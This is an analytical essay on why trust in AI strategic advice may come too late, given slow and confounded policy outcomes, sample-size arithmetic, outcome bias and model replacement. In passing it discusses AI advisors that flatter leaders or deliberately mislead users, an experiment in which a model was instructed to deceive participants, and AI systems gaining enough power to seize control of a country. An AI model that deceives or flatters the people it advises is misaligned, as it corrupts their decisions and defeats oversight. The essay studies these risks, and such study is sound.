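# Slow policy feedback and the problem of trusting AI strategic advisors

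## What it means to trust an AI's strategic advice, and why trust may come too late

Strategic advice is a recommendation about a large, uncertain choice by a government, company or other institution, where the results depend on many actors and appear late. Suppose a government has a month to decide whether to sign a treaty that limits how fast members may train more powerful AI systems. Officials ask an AI system, and it recommends signing. It predicts that the other members will mostly comply and that the country will be safer if it joins. The effects will start to show in about five years, and even then people will disagree about how much the treaty contributed to them.

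An AI advisor is an AI system that makes recommendations but leaves the decisions to people. Before relying on a human advisor, people usually look for a track record, meaning past recommendations or forecasts that they can score against known results. A case joins the record at its resolution, when someone can compare the advice with what happened. A forecast of rain for tomorrow resolves in a day, while the treaty advice takes five years, if it ever resolves cleanly. Warranted trust is reliance that the available evidence justifies, however confident or nervous people feel. For strategic advice, that evidence may arrive only after people have made the decisions they needed it for.

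### Competence, honesty and aims

A government that acts on the treaty advice is trusting the advisor's competence, honesty and aims, and these can fail separately. An incompetent advisor misjudges how rival states behave or how well inspectors can detect cheating. A dishonest one may recommend signing even though it has worked out that the other members will probably cheat. A competent, honest advisor can still serve the wrong aims. It might accept a large economic loss for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe when this government would not, or it might favour whatever suits the company that built it.

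A long run of accurate forecasts is evidence that an AI advisor is competent, but only weak evidence that it is honest, because an advisor waiting to mislead its user on one big question could have the same record. An advisor may also flatter its user. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them as if they were objective analysis, and a leader could be happy with such an advisor for years.

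### Taking advice and handing over the decision

Forecasters who write scenarios of fast AI progress distinguish two kinds of handoff to AI systems. In a trust handoff, people give an AI system the ability to do them serious harm if it tried, and they count on it not to try. In a decision handoff, the system makes the choices, either openly or because the human who signs off approves whatever it recommends.

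Trust handoffs and decision handoffs can both be small or large. A programmer makes a small trust handoff by shipping AI-written code in which they would not notice a planted security hole, and a small decision handoff by approving every design choice after a two-second look. After a large trust handoff, a set of AI systems could seize control of a country if they tried, and after a large decision handoff, they already steer it in practice.

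A government that asks an AI about a treaty and then makes up its own mind has not formally handed over the decision, but this distinction is hard to maintain in practice. If officials cannot check the analysis and have no view of their own to compare it with, their approval adds little, and even a president who personally decides everything from AI-written briefings has come close to handing over the decisions. When a journalist asked how to tell control from mere endorsement, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied, in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), that there is no simple way to monitor whether a leader uses such a system well. She emphasizes the network of institutions that hold a powerful person to account.

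### Felt trust and warranted trust

How much people rely on an AI system is a poor guide to how much they should. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI model, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched.

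The third experiment, with 420 participants, was the hardest test for the advisor because the fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. Switching to the advisor's answer was therefore always a mistake. Among people who learned the right answer after each conversation, 67% switched when the advisor had been right on all four earlier questions, and 21% switched when it had been wrong on all four. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. An earlier experiment, also without feedback, used a fifth question on which participants felt unsure. The always-right advisor persuaded them 90% of the time, and the always-wrong one 89%.

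In most cases, people relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation, before it had proved itself, and relied on it less when feedback exposed mistakes. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, an AI model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded 50%. People who could see that an advisor kept getting things wrong could not tell whether it was deceiving them. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them.

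Participants resisted false answers to some extent, but mostly when they were confident. Across the four experiments, those who were 90% sure of their answer were harder to talk into a false answer than a true one, by about 17 percentage points. At 50% confidence, the gap was about one point. This is a problem for governments, because they tend to ask for advice on questions where they are unsure.

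The percentages will not transfer to a cabinet office. Most participants were psychology students, the questions had a single right answer, and the model was instructed to persuade as hard as it could. Ministers have staff and rival experts, and they usually have more than five minutes. But the dependence on feedback may well transfer. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory often comes late, mixes the effect of the advice with other causes, or never comes.

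### How leaders and officials use AI advice now

People have begun relying on AI before it has established a track record. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey of 130 public sector staff in Scotland, which found that AI tools were in everyday use even though trust in them averaged 4.5 out of 10. Most everyday office use is very different from strategic advice, but the survey shows that people use systems they say they do not trust.

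The best-known case at the top of a government is US President Donald Trump's use of Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot. In December 2025, according to an official who was present, Trump spent hours questioning Grok and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would likely celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, celebrations broke out, and he came away thinking Grok "ingenious", according to officials cited in a *Time* passage that Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026) reproduces. There is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

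If the officials' account is right, Trump's confidence grew out of one forecast that came true within weeks. The forecast was about how crowds would react, and many analysts would have predicted the same reaction for an unpopular ruler. The strategic question is whether capturing Maduro served the United States, and that will take years to resolve.

Errors that are easier to check do come to light. In a partisan letter demanding that the White House preserve its exchanges with chatbots, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) cite press reports of a near miss. The US military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship that an intelligence report had linked to a nuclear weapons programme, when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. This error could be caught in time because a ship's cargo, unlike the five-year effect of a treaty, can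 be established before anyone acts.

### Understanding and building

The researcher Lukas Finnveden returns to the contrast between checkable and uncheckable work throughout the Forethought essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means how people and institutions find out what is true. Finnveden separates tasks of "understanding", such as forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from tasks of "building", such as coding, AI research, biological research and making robots.

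Building things typically gives better feedback than strategic advice does. A program, for example, either runs or crashes. Building is also easier to model precisely with mathematics, and such models are more useful there. Its problems tend to be specialised, whereas a judgement about a treaty has to draw on messy evidence from many fields. Building is also usually less political, so there is less bias to correct for. Finnveden acknowledges that all four differences have exceptions, and they are easy to find. An election forecast can be checked on a known date, while a new drug's rarer side effects can take years to appear.

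Developers improve AI systems by rewarding good outputs, so the systems may end up less capable at tasks where nobody can tell which outputs were good. Users also lack the results they would need to judge how capable the systems are at those tasks. Finnveden's example is that people can more easily measure whether they have developed a powerful technology than whether they correctly forecast that releasing it would lead to an irreversible catastrophe.

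Governments had this problem long before AI. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and tied payment to results. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a particular company, so the ministry was paying for results it could not adequately measure. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

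### The argument in five premises

Put together, these points make an argument against relying on AI strategic advisors when it would matter most:

1. Reliance on high-stakes advice needs evidence that the advisor is competent, is honest and serves the user's aims.
2. The most direct evidence, the outcomes of past advice, arrives late. The time between giving advice and its resolution is the outcome lag, and for strategic advice it often runs to years.
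3. Other causes confound those outcomes: they could have produced the same result whatever the advice was.
4. Proxy evidence, meaning evidence of an advisor's quality that does not wait for the results of its strategic advice, cannot fill the gap.
5. In a rapid takeoff, a period in which AI automates AI research and capabilities advance in months as far as they used to in years, the largest decisions come before enough outcomes have resolved.

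So trust in AI strategic advice will not be warranted in time.

The argument depends most on its premise about proxy evidence. If short-range forecasts, tests on past cases or expert scrutiny of the reasoning can justify reliance, the conclusion does not follow, however late and muddled the outcomes are. Finnveden, whose contrast helps to motivate the worry, proposes several ways around it. Developers could train capable models only on old data and test their long-range forecasts against events that have already happened. They could also train models on the feedback of skilled forecasters and policy analysts, or run experiments to find which kinds of argument tend to lead people to the truth. The probation reform provides some evidence that a plan can be judged soundly before the data arrive. Gilbert calls its failure predictable, something that anyone working directly in the field could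 have explained, and probation staff did object, though failures often look predictable afterwards.

How much evidence we need before relying on an AI for high-stakes decisions depends on the alternative. Gilbert recalls watching policy take shape overnight in a Downing Street room, among four men from the same school with pizza and beer. An AI advisor with a thin track record might still be a better bet than that. The forecasters who separate the two kinds of handoff go further, arguing that in an arms race on the edge of war, handing power to AI systems that nobody has good grounds to trust could be the least bad option left. That would justify taking the gamble, but the trust would still be unwarranted.

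The premises that results arrive late and are confounded apply more to treaties and prison reform than to strategy in general. Some large choices produce clear results within months, and an advisor used by many governments would collect cases faster than any single official could. It is still unclear, though, whether we can learn enough about the slow cases from the quicker ones.

People also disagree about the timing. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber sees trusted advisors as a way through a rapid takeoff. If governments and citizens had advisors with reliable methods for finding the truth, and could trust one another's advisors as well as their own, the advisors would warn against an uncontrolled takeoff if it was dangerous, and everyone could coordinate around the warning. This would work only if the trust was in place before the takeoff. Goldhaber concedes that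 validating the wisdom of the advice may be too hard, and that trustworthy advisors may take much longer to build than smarter ones.

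## How many resolved cases a track record needs, and how long they take

How long a government must wait to score a piece of advice depends on the policy, and interest rates are among the quicker cases. Burr and Willems (2024), in *About a rate of (general) interest*, report the Bank of England staff's view that a rate change typically has its largest effects on prices and output one to three years later. Havránek and Rusnák (2012), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, pooled 67 studies and found that prices take 29 months on average to reach their low point after a rate rise, and 25 to 50 months in large developed countries. These are averages over many rate changes, and nobody can tell what one particular rise did just by looking at prices 29 months later.

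Sanctions often take longer. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Among sanctions that have ended, those from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average and those from the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. The second figure is probably too low, because it leaves out sanctions from that decade that are still running. Of the sanctions imposed in the 2020s, 95% remain in place. According to CEPR, a network of economists, the average episode lasted eight or nine years between 1946 and 1989 and about four years after 1990. Sanctions are hard to score even when they end. The database relies on official statements to classify cases as successes or failures, and Felbermayr and colleagues warn that a government's aims may have changed by the time it lifts a sanction.

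In *Comprehensive School Reform and Student Achievement*, Borman, Hewes and colleagues (2002) reviewed the evidence on 29 programmes that reorganise whole schools. They found particularly strong effects in schools that had kept a programme going for five years or more. They also complained that research on a reform sometimes arrives only after schools have moved on to the next one.

Arms control policies take even longer to judge, and the judgment can change. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 and gave both countries seven years to meet its limits. Both announced that they had done so on time. Russia suspended its implementation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

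An earlier treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, is harder to score. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline. The United States first accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and the treaty ended in August 2019 over a Russian missile that all NATO members agreed was in breach. An advisor who recommended signing looked right in 1991, but by 2019 the answer depended on how much weight one gave to the destroyed missiles and the years of restraint. Whoever keeps an advisor's record therefore has to set the scoring date in advance, or people will later pick the date that suits them.

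### How many cases it takes to show skill

Suppose officials could score every recommendation as right or wrong, ignoring for now the other causes that can make good advice turn out badly. They want to know whether an AI advisor is more accurate than a baseline, such as their own experts or a simple rule like "continue the present policy". If the baseline's true accuracy is 60% and the advisor's is 70%, the advisor will on average get only one more case right out of ten, and luck could easily produce or erase a difference that small.

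The officials first choose how much risk of error to accept. A common choice is a 5% risk of declaring an advisor better when it only matches the baseline (a one-sided 5% test), and an 80% chance of recognising the better advisor when they have one (80% power). The number of independent cases they need is then

n = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the baseline's success rate, 0.6, and p₁ is the advisor's, 0.7. The two z values translate the chosen risks into distances on the normal curve: z₁ is 1.645 for the 5% test and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The first product is 1.645 × 0.490 = 0.806 and the second is 0.842 × 0.458 = 0.386. They add up to 1.192. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 gives 11.92, and squaring that gives about 142 cases. The advisor passes if it gets at least 95 of them right.

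The number of cases depends most on the gap between the advisor's accuracy and the baseline, because the formula squares that gap. An advisor that is right 80% of the time needs about 33 cases to be distinguished from the 60% baseline, while one that is right 65% of the time needs 583. Officials could also accept weaker evidence. If they tolerate a one-in-five risk of each kind of error, 64 cases are enough for the advisor that is right 70% of the time.

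Someone who distrusts significance tests can use a Bayesian calculation instead, which gives nearly the same answer. It starts with even odds that the advisor is right 70% of the time rather than 60%. Each correct recommendation multiplies the odds of 70% by 7/6, and each wrong one multiplies them by 3/4. If the advisor is right 70% of the time, the odds take about 139 cases, on average, to reach 20 to 1. Proxy evidence about the advisor would justify better starting odds and shorten the wait.

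### Showing that disasters are rare

An advisor can be right 70% of the time and still recommend something catastrophic once in fifty cases. For the largest decisions, officials will care more about the rate of catastrophic advice than about the advisor's overall accuracy.

Suppose the officials want to show, with 95% confidence, that disastrous advice occurs in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing n cases in a row without a disaster would be 0.99ⁿ. After 100 cases that chance is still 37%, so a clean record of 100 is weak evidence. The chance drops below 5% when n exceeds ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), which is 298.1, so the officials need 299 cases without a disaster. If one disaster occurs, they need 473 cases in total.

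Even an advisor whose true disaster rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 299 cases without a disaster. A 1% limit may also be too lenient for decisions about war or about releasing a dangerous technology. To show a rate below 0.1%, officials would need 2,995 clean cases. A clean record of 20 cases is compatible with a disaster rate of up to 14%, though it would impress most people in a human advisor.

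### From cases to years

The last case that the officials need cannot resolve until the advisor has given that advice and the outcome lag has passed. So the time to a track record is roughly

time = outcome lag + (cases needed ÷ independent cases per year).

Four years is a reasonable middle value for the lag. It is close to CEPR's average for recent sanctions, longer than the average for interest rates and shorter than the seven years of New START. At 20 cases a year, 142 cases take 7.1 years to accumulate, and the last of them resolve four years later, for a total of about 11 years.

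| Independent cases per year | 142 cases, four-year lag | 299 cases, four-year lag | 142 cases, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.1 years | 19.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 100 | 5.4 years | 7.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 0.6 years |

Twenty cases a year is a lot for one kind of decision. The 1,547 sanctions in the database average about 21 a year for the whole world. The pace has since risen. The number of active programmes grew from about 200 to about 600 in ten years, which required an average of at least 40 new ones a year. An AI advisor consulted on 40 sanctions decisions a year would still need more than seven years to complete its record.

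An AI can advise on far more cases than a human advisor, who might handle a few dozen such decisions in a career. But mass use shortens only the second term of the formula. Even with a million cases a year, officials would still wait four years for the first results. If the lag were six months, a widely used advisor could have a respectable record within eight months, so an AI benefits more from mass use when the lag is short.

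Lags also vary among cases of the same type of policy, which biases the early record. Sanctions that succeed quickly, or that governments quickly abandon, resolve first. After three years, an advisor's scored cases would mostly be these, and the slow cases, where advice is probably hardest to give, would be missing. To get a fair sample, officials have to choose a group of cases at the start and wait for nearly all of them to resolve.

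### Forecasts that nobody can score

The calculation so far assumes that every case eventually gets a score. Luke Muehlhauser tested something close to that assumption in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts. To avoid waiting another decade for results, Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The main finding was that very little could be learned from them.

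Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", but it did not specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual number, but these differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, that is, whether events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Usually nobody had measured a baseline either, like the 60% in the calculation above. Without one, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

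Incentives were also weak. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. When one method seemed to beat another, people could rarely work out why because of how the studies were designed.

Open Philanthropy also funded a new attempt, for which Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them government or United Nations reports, and judged 761 specific enough to assess. Her team verified 435 of these, or 57%. They dropped the rest for lack of time as well as reliable information, so a larger budget would have let them verify more. But even though Open Philanthropy had picked the documents partly for their rigour, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. Some forecasts concerned countries that no longer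 existed by the due date, such as Yugoslavia. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions about accuracy from the results, in part because the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would happen.

If officials could score only 57% of an AI's recommendations, they would need about 250 recommendations to get 142 scored cases. With 20 recommendations a year and a four-year lag, the wait would grow from 11 years to more than 16.

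An AI advisor's users could avoid much of this loss, because the old forecasters' failings came mostly from poor preparation. Users can ask the advisor for probabilities, record what a simple baseline would have recommended and set a scoring date. For questions that are hard to word precisely, Muehlhauser suggests naming a person or panel now who will later decide whether the forecast came true, and having the forecaster predict their verdict. This is expensive, but it suits strategic advice, where the vague questions are often the important ones. These steps don't remove the wait, since, as Muehlhauser notes, a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a large study of expert political forecasts in 2005, only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of its 25-year ones.

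### Many clients, few independent cases

The formulas also assume that cases are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the result of another. Widespread use of a single AI makes this assumption less realistic. Suppose a thousand companies ask the same model whether to build factories in a certain country, and it recommends that they do. The advice would fail in all thousand cases if war broke out there. Even if peace held and every factory succeeded, officials would mostly have learned that the model was right about whether war would break out in one country.

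Statisticians measure this overlap with the correlation ρ between the results of any two cases, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. The effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative about the advisor's average success rate, is

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.1, ten cases are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. The effective number never exceeds 10, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. However many clients use the model, the effective number can reach 142 only if ρ is below about 0.007, and 299 only if ρ is below about 0.0033. The second limit is only a rough guide for disasters, which may come in clusters.

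The value 0.1 is an illustrative assumption. The right value depends on what clients ask, and measuring it also requires resolved cases. Cases are correlated when they depend on the same event or the same judgement. Using the same model does not by itself make them correlated, just as repeated tosses of one coin are independent. Successive interest-rate decisions can be correlated because a central bank that decides eight times a year will make about 19 more decisions before prices have fully responded to the first, and one energy shock could affect them all.

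This suggests collecting different questions instead of more clients. If the thousand cases are spread over 20 unrelated questions with 50 clients each, and ρ stays at 0.1 within each question, each group of 50 is worth about 8.5 independent cases. The whole set is then worth about 169, enough for the test of skill. But 20 strategic questions may not be unrelated. Advice on trade, energy and alliances might all depend on one assumption about how China will behave, and an advisor that got this wrong would be wrong on all three.

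### Models that developers replace before their advice resolves

A human advisor with a ten-year record is still recognisably the same person, but leading AI developers release new models every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones. If a developer replaces its model once a year and the outcome lag is four years, then by the time a government can score a model's first recommendations, that model is four generations old. The model it now uses has no resolved cases, and the next one will also have none when it arrives.

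The government could count the old model's record toward the new one. The two may share much of their training data and methods, and the same people may have tested them. If the new model also does better on every question that resolves quickly, it would be a little surprising for it to do worse on the slow ones. People often make this kind of inference, for instance when they board a new type of aircraft because the manufacturer's earlier ones were safe.

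But the inference is much safer for competence than for honesty or aims. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, and a more capable model with the aim of misleading its users would be better at it. Muehlhauser was cautious about a much smaller extrapolation, from other people's forecasts to those of Open Philanthropy's own staff. The staff's calibration training and knowledge of Tetlock's results should have made their forecasts more accurate, but they wrote their questions quickly and often vaguely, which should have had the opposite effect. Muehlhauser could not tell how far the earlier results applied, even though humans had made both sets of forecasts.

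One compromise is to give the predecessor's cases less weight. If each counts as a quarter of a new case, the predecessor's 142 cases count as about 36, and the successor needs another 106 of its own. But there is no obvious way to choose the weight, and the successor's cases still take four years to resolve. Officials could also put current questions to both models. The old record lends some support to advice the two models agree on, but when they disagree it mostly supports the old model, and those are the questions where a better model would be useful.

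People could also trust the developer instead of any one model. They would then need evidence that the company reliably produces good advisors. Each of its models counts as one case, and there are few of them. By the same arithmetic as before, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of a developer's new models turn out to be disastrous advisors would take 29 consecutive releases without a disastrous one. At two releases a year, that would take more than 14 years, plus the time needed to see how the last model's advice turned out.

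The government could instead keep using the old model, if it has a copy or a contract that obliges the developer to keep the model running. The track record would then still apply to the system giving the advice. Officials would have to tell the model what had happened since its training, and several generations of newer systems would have surpassed it. The old model could still be the better choice for a question much like the ones in its record.

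## Why a good or bad outcome says little about the advice

Counting resolved cases helps only if officials can judge each recommendation right or wrong once they know its results. They usually cannot do this from the outcome alone, because other causes also affect it.

### Scoring one recommendation

In January 2009, during a deep recession, the economists Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein published the incoming Obama administration's case for a stimulus of about $775 billion. They forecast unemployment of 7.0% in late 2010 with the stimulus and 8.8% without it. Congress passed a stimulus law the next month. Judging the advice requires knowing the outcome, what would have happened without the law, how closely Congress followed the advice, and what the advisors could have known at the time.

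Unemployment was 10% in December 2009, and the House Ways and Means Committee's *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), a partisan attack, presented the figure as evidence that the law had failed.

But 10% unemployment was worse than Romer and Bernstein had forecast even without a stimulus. Either the stimulus did harm, or the recession was deeper than they thought. Four days before their forecast, the economist Mark Zandi had forecast 11% without a stimulus and a little under 9% with a similar one. Both forecasts put the effect of a stimulus at around two percentage points, but Zandi expected a deeper recession. A single unemployment figure is not enough to separate the effect of the stimulus from the depth of the recession.

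The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* estimated that the law raised the number of people in work in the third quarter of 2009 by between 600,000 and 1.6 million. The range stayed wide even as more data came in. Five years after the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office (2014) explained that the new data added little because nobody can observe how the economy would have performed without the law.

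Congress followed the advice at least roughly. Romer and Bernstein had analysed a typical package and warned that the results would change as Congress settled the details (quoted by beSpacific). The Congressional Budget Office later put the law's cost at about $830 billion over 2009–2019. That is similar to the total Romer and Bernstein had analysed, but it does not show that the money was spent in the way or at the speed they had assumed.

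In December 2008, staff at the US central bank expected unemployment to peak at 8.2%, according to Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic (and Correct) Side*. Romer and Bernstein were too optimistic about the recession, but so were other well-informed people. The Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) made more useful criticisms, which came before the results and don't depend on them. It objected that their analysis gave no useful standard for measuring success and relied on historical data from very different conditions.

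### What one success is worth

Suppose an official thinks an advisor is equally likely to be good or poor. Good advice leads to success 75% of the time and poor advice 65%. After one success, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the advisor is good as

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.375 / 0.700 = 0.536,

or about 54%. One failure would lower it to 42%. Even ten successes in a row would raise it only to 81%.

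Confounding can explain why the two success rates are so close. Suppose 60% of cases succeed whatever the government does, 20% fail whatever it does, and the remaining 20% depend on the advice. If a good advisor gets three-quarters of those remaining cases right and a poor one gets a quarter right, their overall success rates are 75% and 65%. An official who knew that a case depended on the advice could learn much more from it, since one success would raise the probability that the advisor is good from 50% to 75%. But the official would have to know what would have happened under the other choice to identify such a case.

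### Outcome bias

People also judge decisions by their outcomes when those outcomes add no information about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told participants everything relevant that a decision-maker had known, and then how the decision turned out. In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case was a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision to operate at 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the bias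 again.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

Participants might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. An official who could somehow see how the rejected option would have turned out might therefore misuse that information too.

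The last experiment was about letting someone else make decisions. Another student drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switched to a half-red deck for the second draw. Red cards won money for both the student and the participant. Switching makes more sense after a losing draw, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few reds. But when both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let this student choose for them and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 less. About half did not change their minds.

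Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker might be hiding them. This may often be true of AI advisors, which can draw on more material than officials have time to read. When it is true, a failure should lower officials' trust somewhat, but only as much as the probabilities justify.

Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on future events, gave Francesca Hong overwhelming odds of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary in August 2026, and she lost. The upset damaged the markets' reputation as close to infallible, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*. They should never have had that reputation, because candidates with a 90% chance of winning should lose one time in ten. For the same reason,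 one upset is weak evidence against the markets.

### Advice that nobody followed

Officials see results only for advice that someone followed. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never learns how the low scorers would have done. If the manager also gives the new hires excellent mentors, the test will seem to predict performance better than it does. Ministers may similarly boost a plan they have adopted by putting their best staff on it.

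Suppose that 60% of an AI advisor's recommendations would succeed if followed. Officials follow only the half they find convincing, and 75% of those succeed. Only 45% of the rejected half would have succeeded, but the officials' record doesn't include those. Impressed by the 75%, the officials start following every recommendation, and their success rate falls to 60% because the earlier rate depended on their own judgement as well as the advisor's.

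Rejecting an advisor can also make a bad impression permanent. Hogarth and colleagues cite managers who drop a new process because it starts badly and so never find out whether it would have worked. A government that stops consulting an advisor after an early failure has the same problem.

### Advice that changes what it predicts

Advice can fail because acting on it changes the pattern it was based on. Economists once found in past data that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that such relationships may not hold once governments try to use them, because workers and firms will come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. Economists call this the Lucas critique. An AI trained on a century of policy data could make the same mistake of relying on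 relationships that change when governments act on them.

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when making it changes the thing predicted. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of an election in which voters respond to the forecasts. Suppose an AI advisor's estimates of the chance that banks will fail become public. If it announces 5%, depositors stay calm and 5% of the banks fail, but if it announces 60%, they rush to withdraw their money and 60% fail. An advisor that always announced 5% and one that always announced 60% would both be perfectly calibrated, even though the second one's forecasts would cause many more banks to fail.

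Hogarth and colleagues retell the true story of an early 20th-century physician in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He was infecting patients with his hands when he felt their tongues to examine them.

### Disasters that leave no trace

Advice that prevents a disaster may leave no visible evidence that it was good. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary.

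A quiet period is weak evidence that advice was good, even when the advice was excellent. Suppose a type of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and an advisor recommends a safety rule that would halve that chance if the advisor is right and do nothing if the advisor is wrong. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the rule works and 82% if it does not. An official who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 53% after a quiet decade. Quiet periods also get little study. As Baron and Hershey remark, people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

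### Why conditional forecasts do not give causal effects

Officials could instead ask for conditional forecasts. An advisor might put the chance of a serious AI accident within ten years at 10% if the country signs a treaty and 15% if it does not. Only one of these forecasts can be checked against what happens, because the country either signs or does not. Even if both are accurate, the treaty may not be the cause of the lower risk. A government that signs is probably more cautious about AI anyway, and would probably face a lower risk even without the treaty.

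Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(Y | X), the probability of Y on learning that X has happened. To decide whether to do X, officials need P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if they make X happen.

The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen if an institution takes a certain action and get their money back if it does not. He calls government by such markets futarchy. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) shows their appeal by using ordinary prediction markets to estimate the effect of replacing a candidate. After a scandal, the chance that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and his party's chance of winning rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the party's 9-point gain by 0.87, the increase in the probability that he would drop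 out, suggests that replacing him was worth about 10 points. As the post acknowledges, this assumes that the scandal did not change the party's chances in any other way.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) argued that decision markets have the same problem, which *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had raised ten years earlier. Suppose there are markets on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump does or does not impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The no-fly zone might itself lead to war, but it would also suggest that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things, and the market price would include both risks.

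Dynomight also showed how a market could favour the worse option. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher price when the market closes gets flipped. Bets on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. If traders will learn which kind coin B is before the close, a bet on B pays $1 if it always lands heads and is refunded if it always lands tails. B is then a bargain at any price under $1, even though coin A is the better choice until traders learn B's type. Coin B rose to about 90% when Bolton Bailey ran this market on the prediction site Manifold, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

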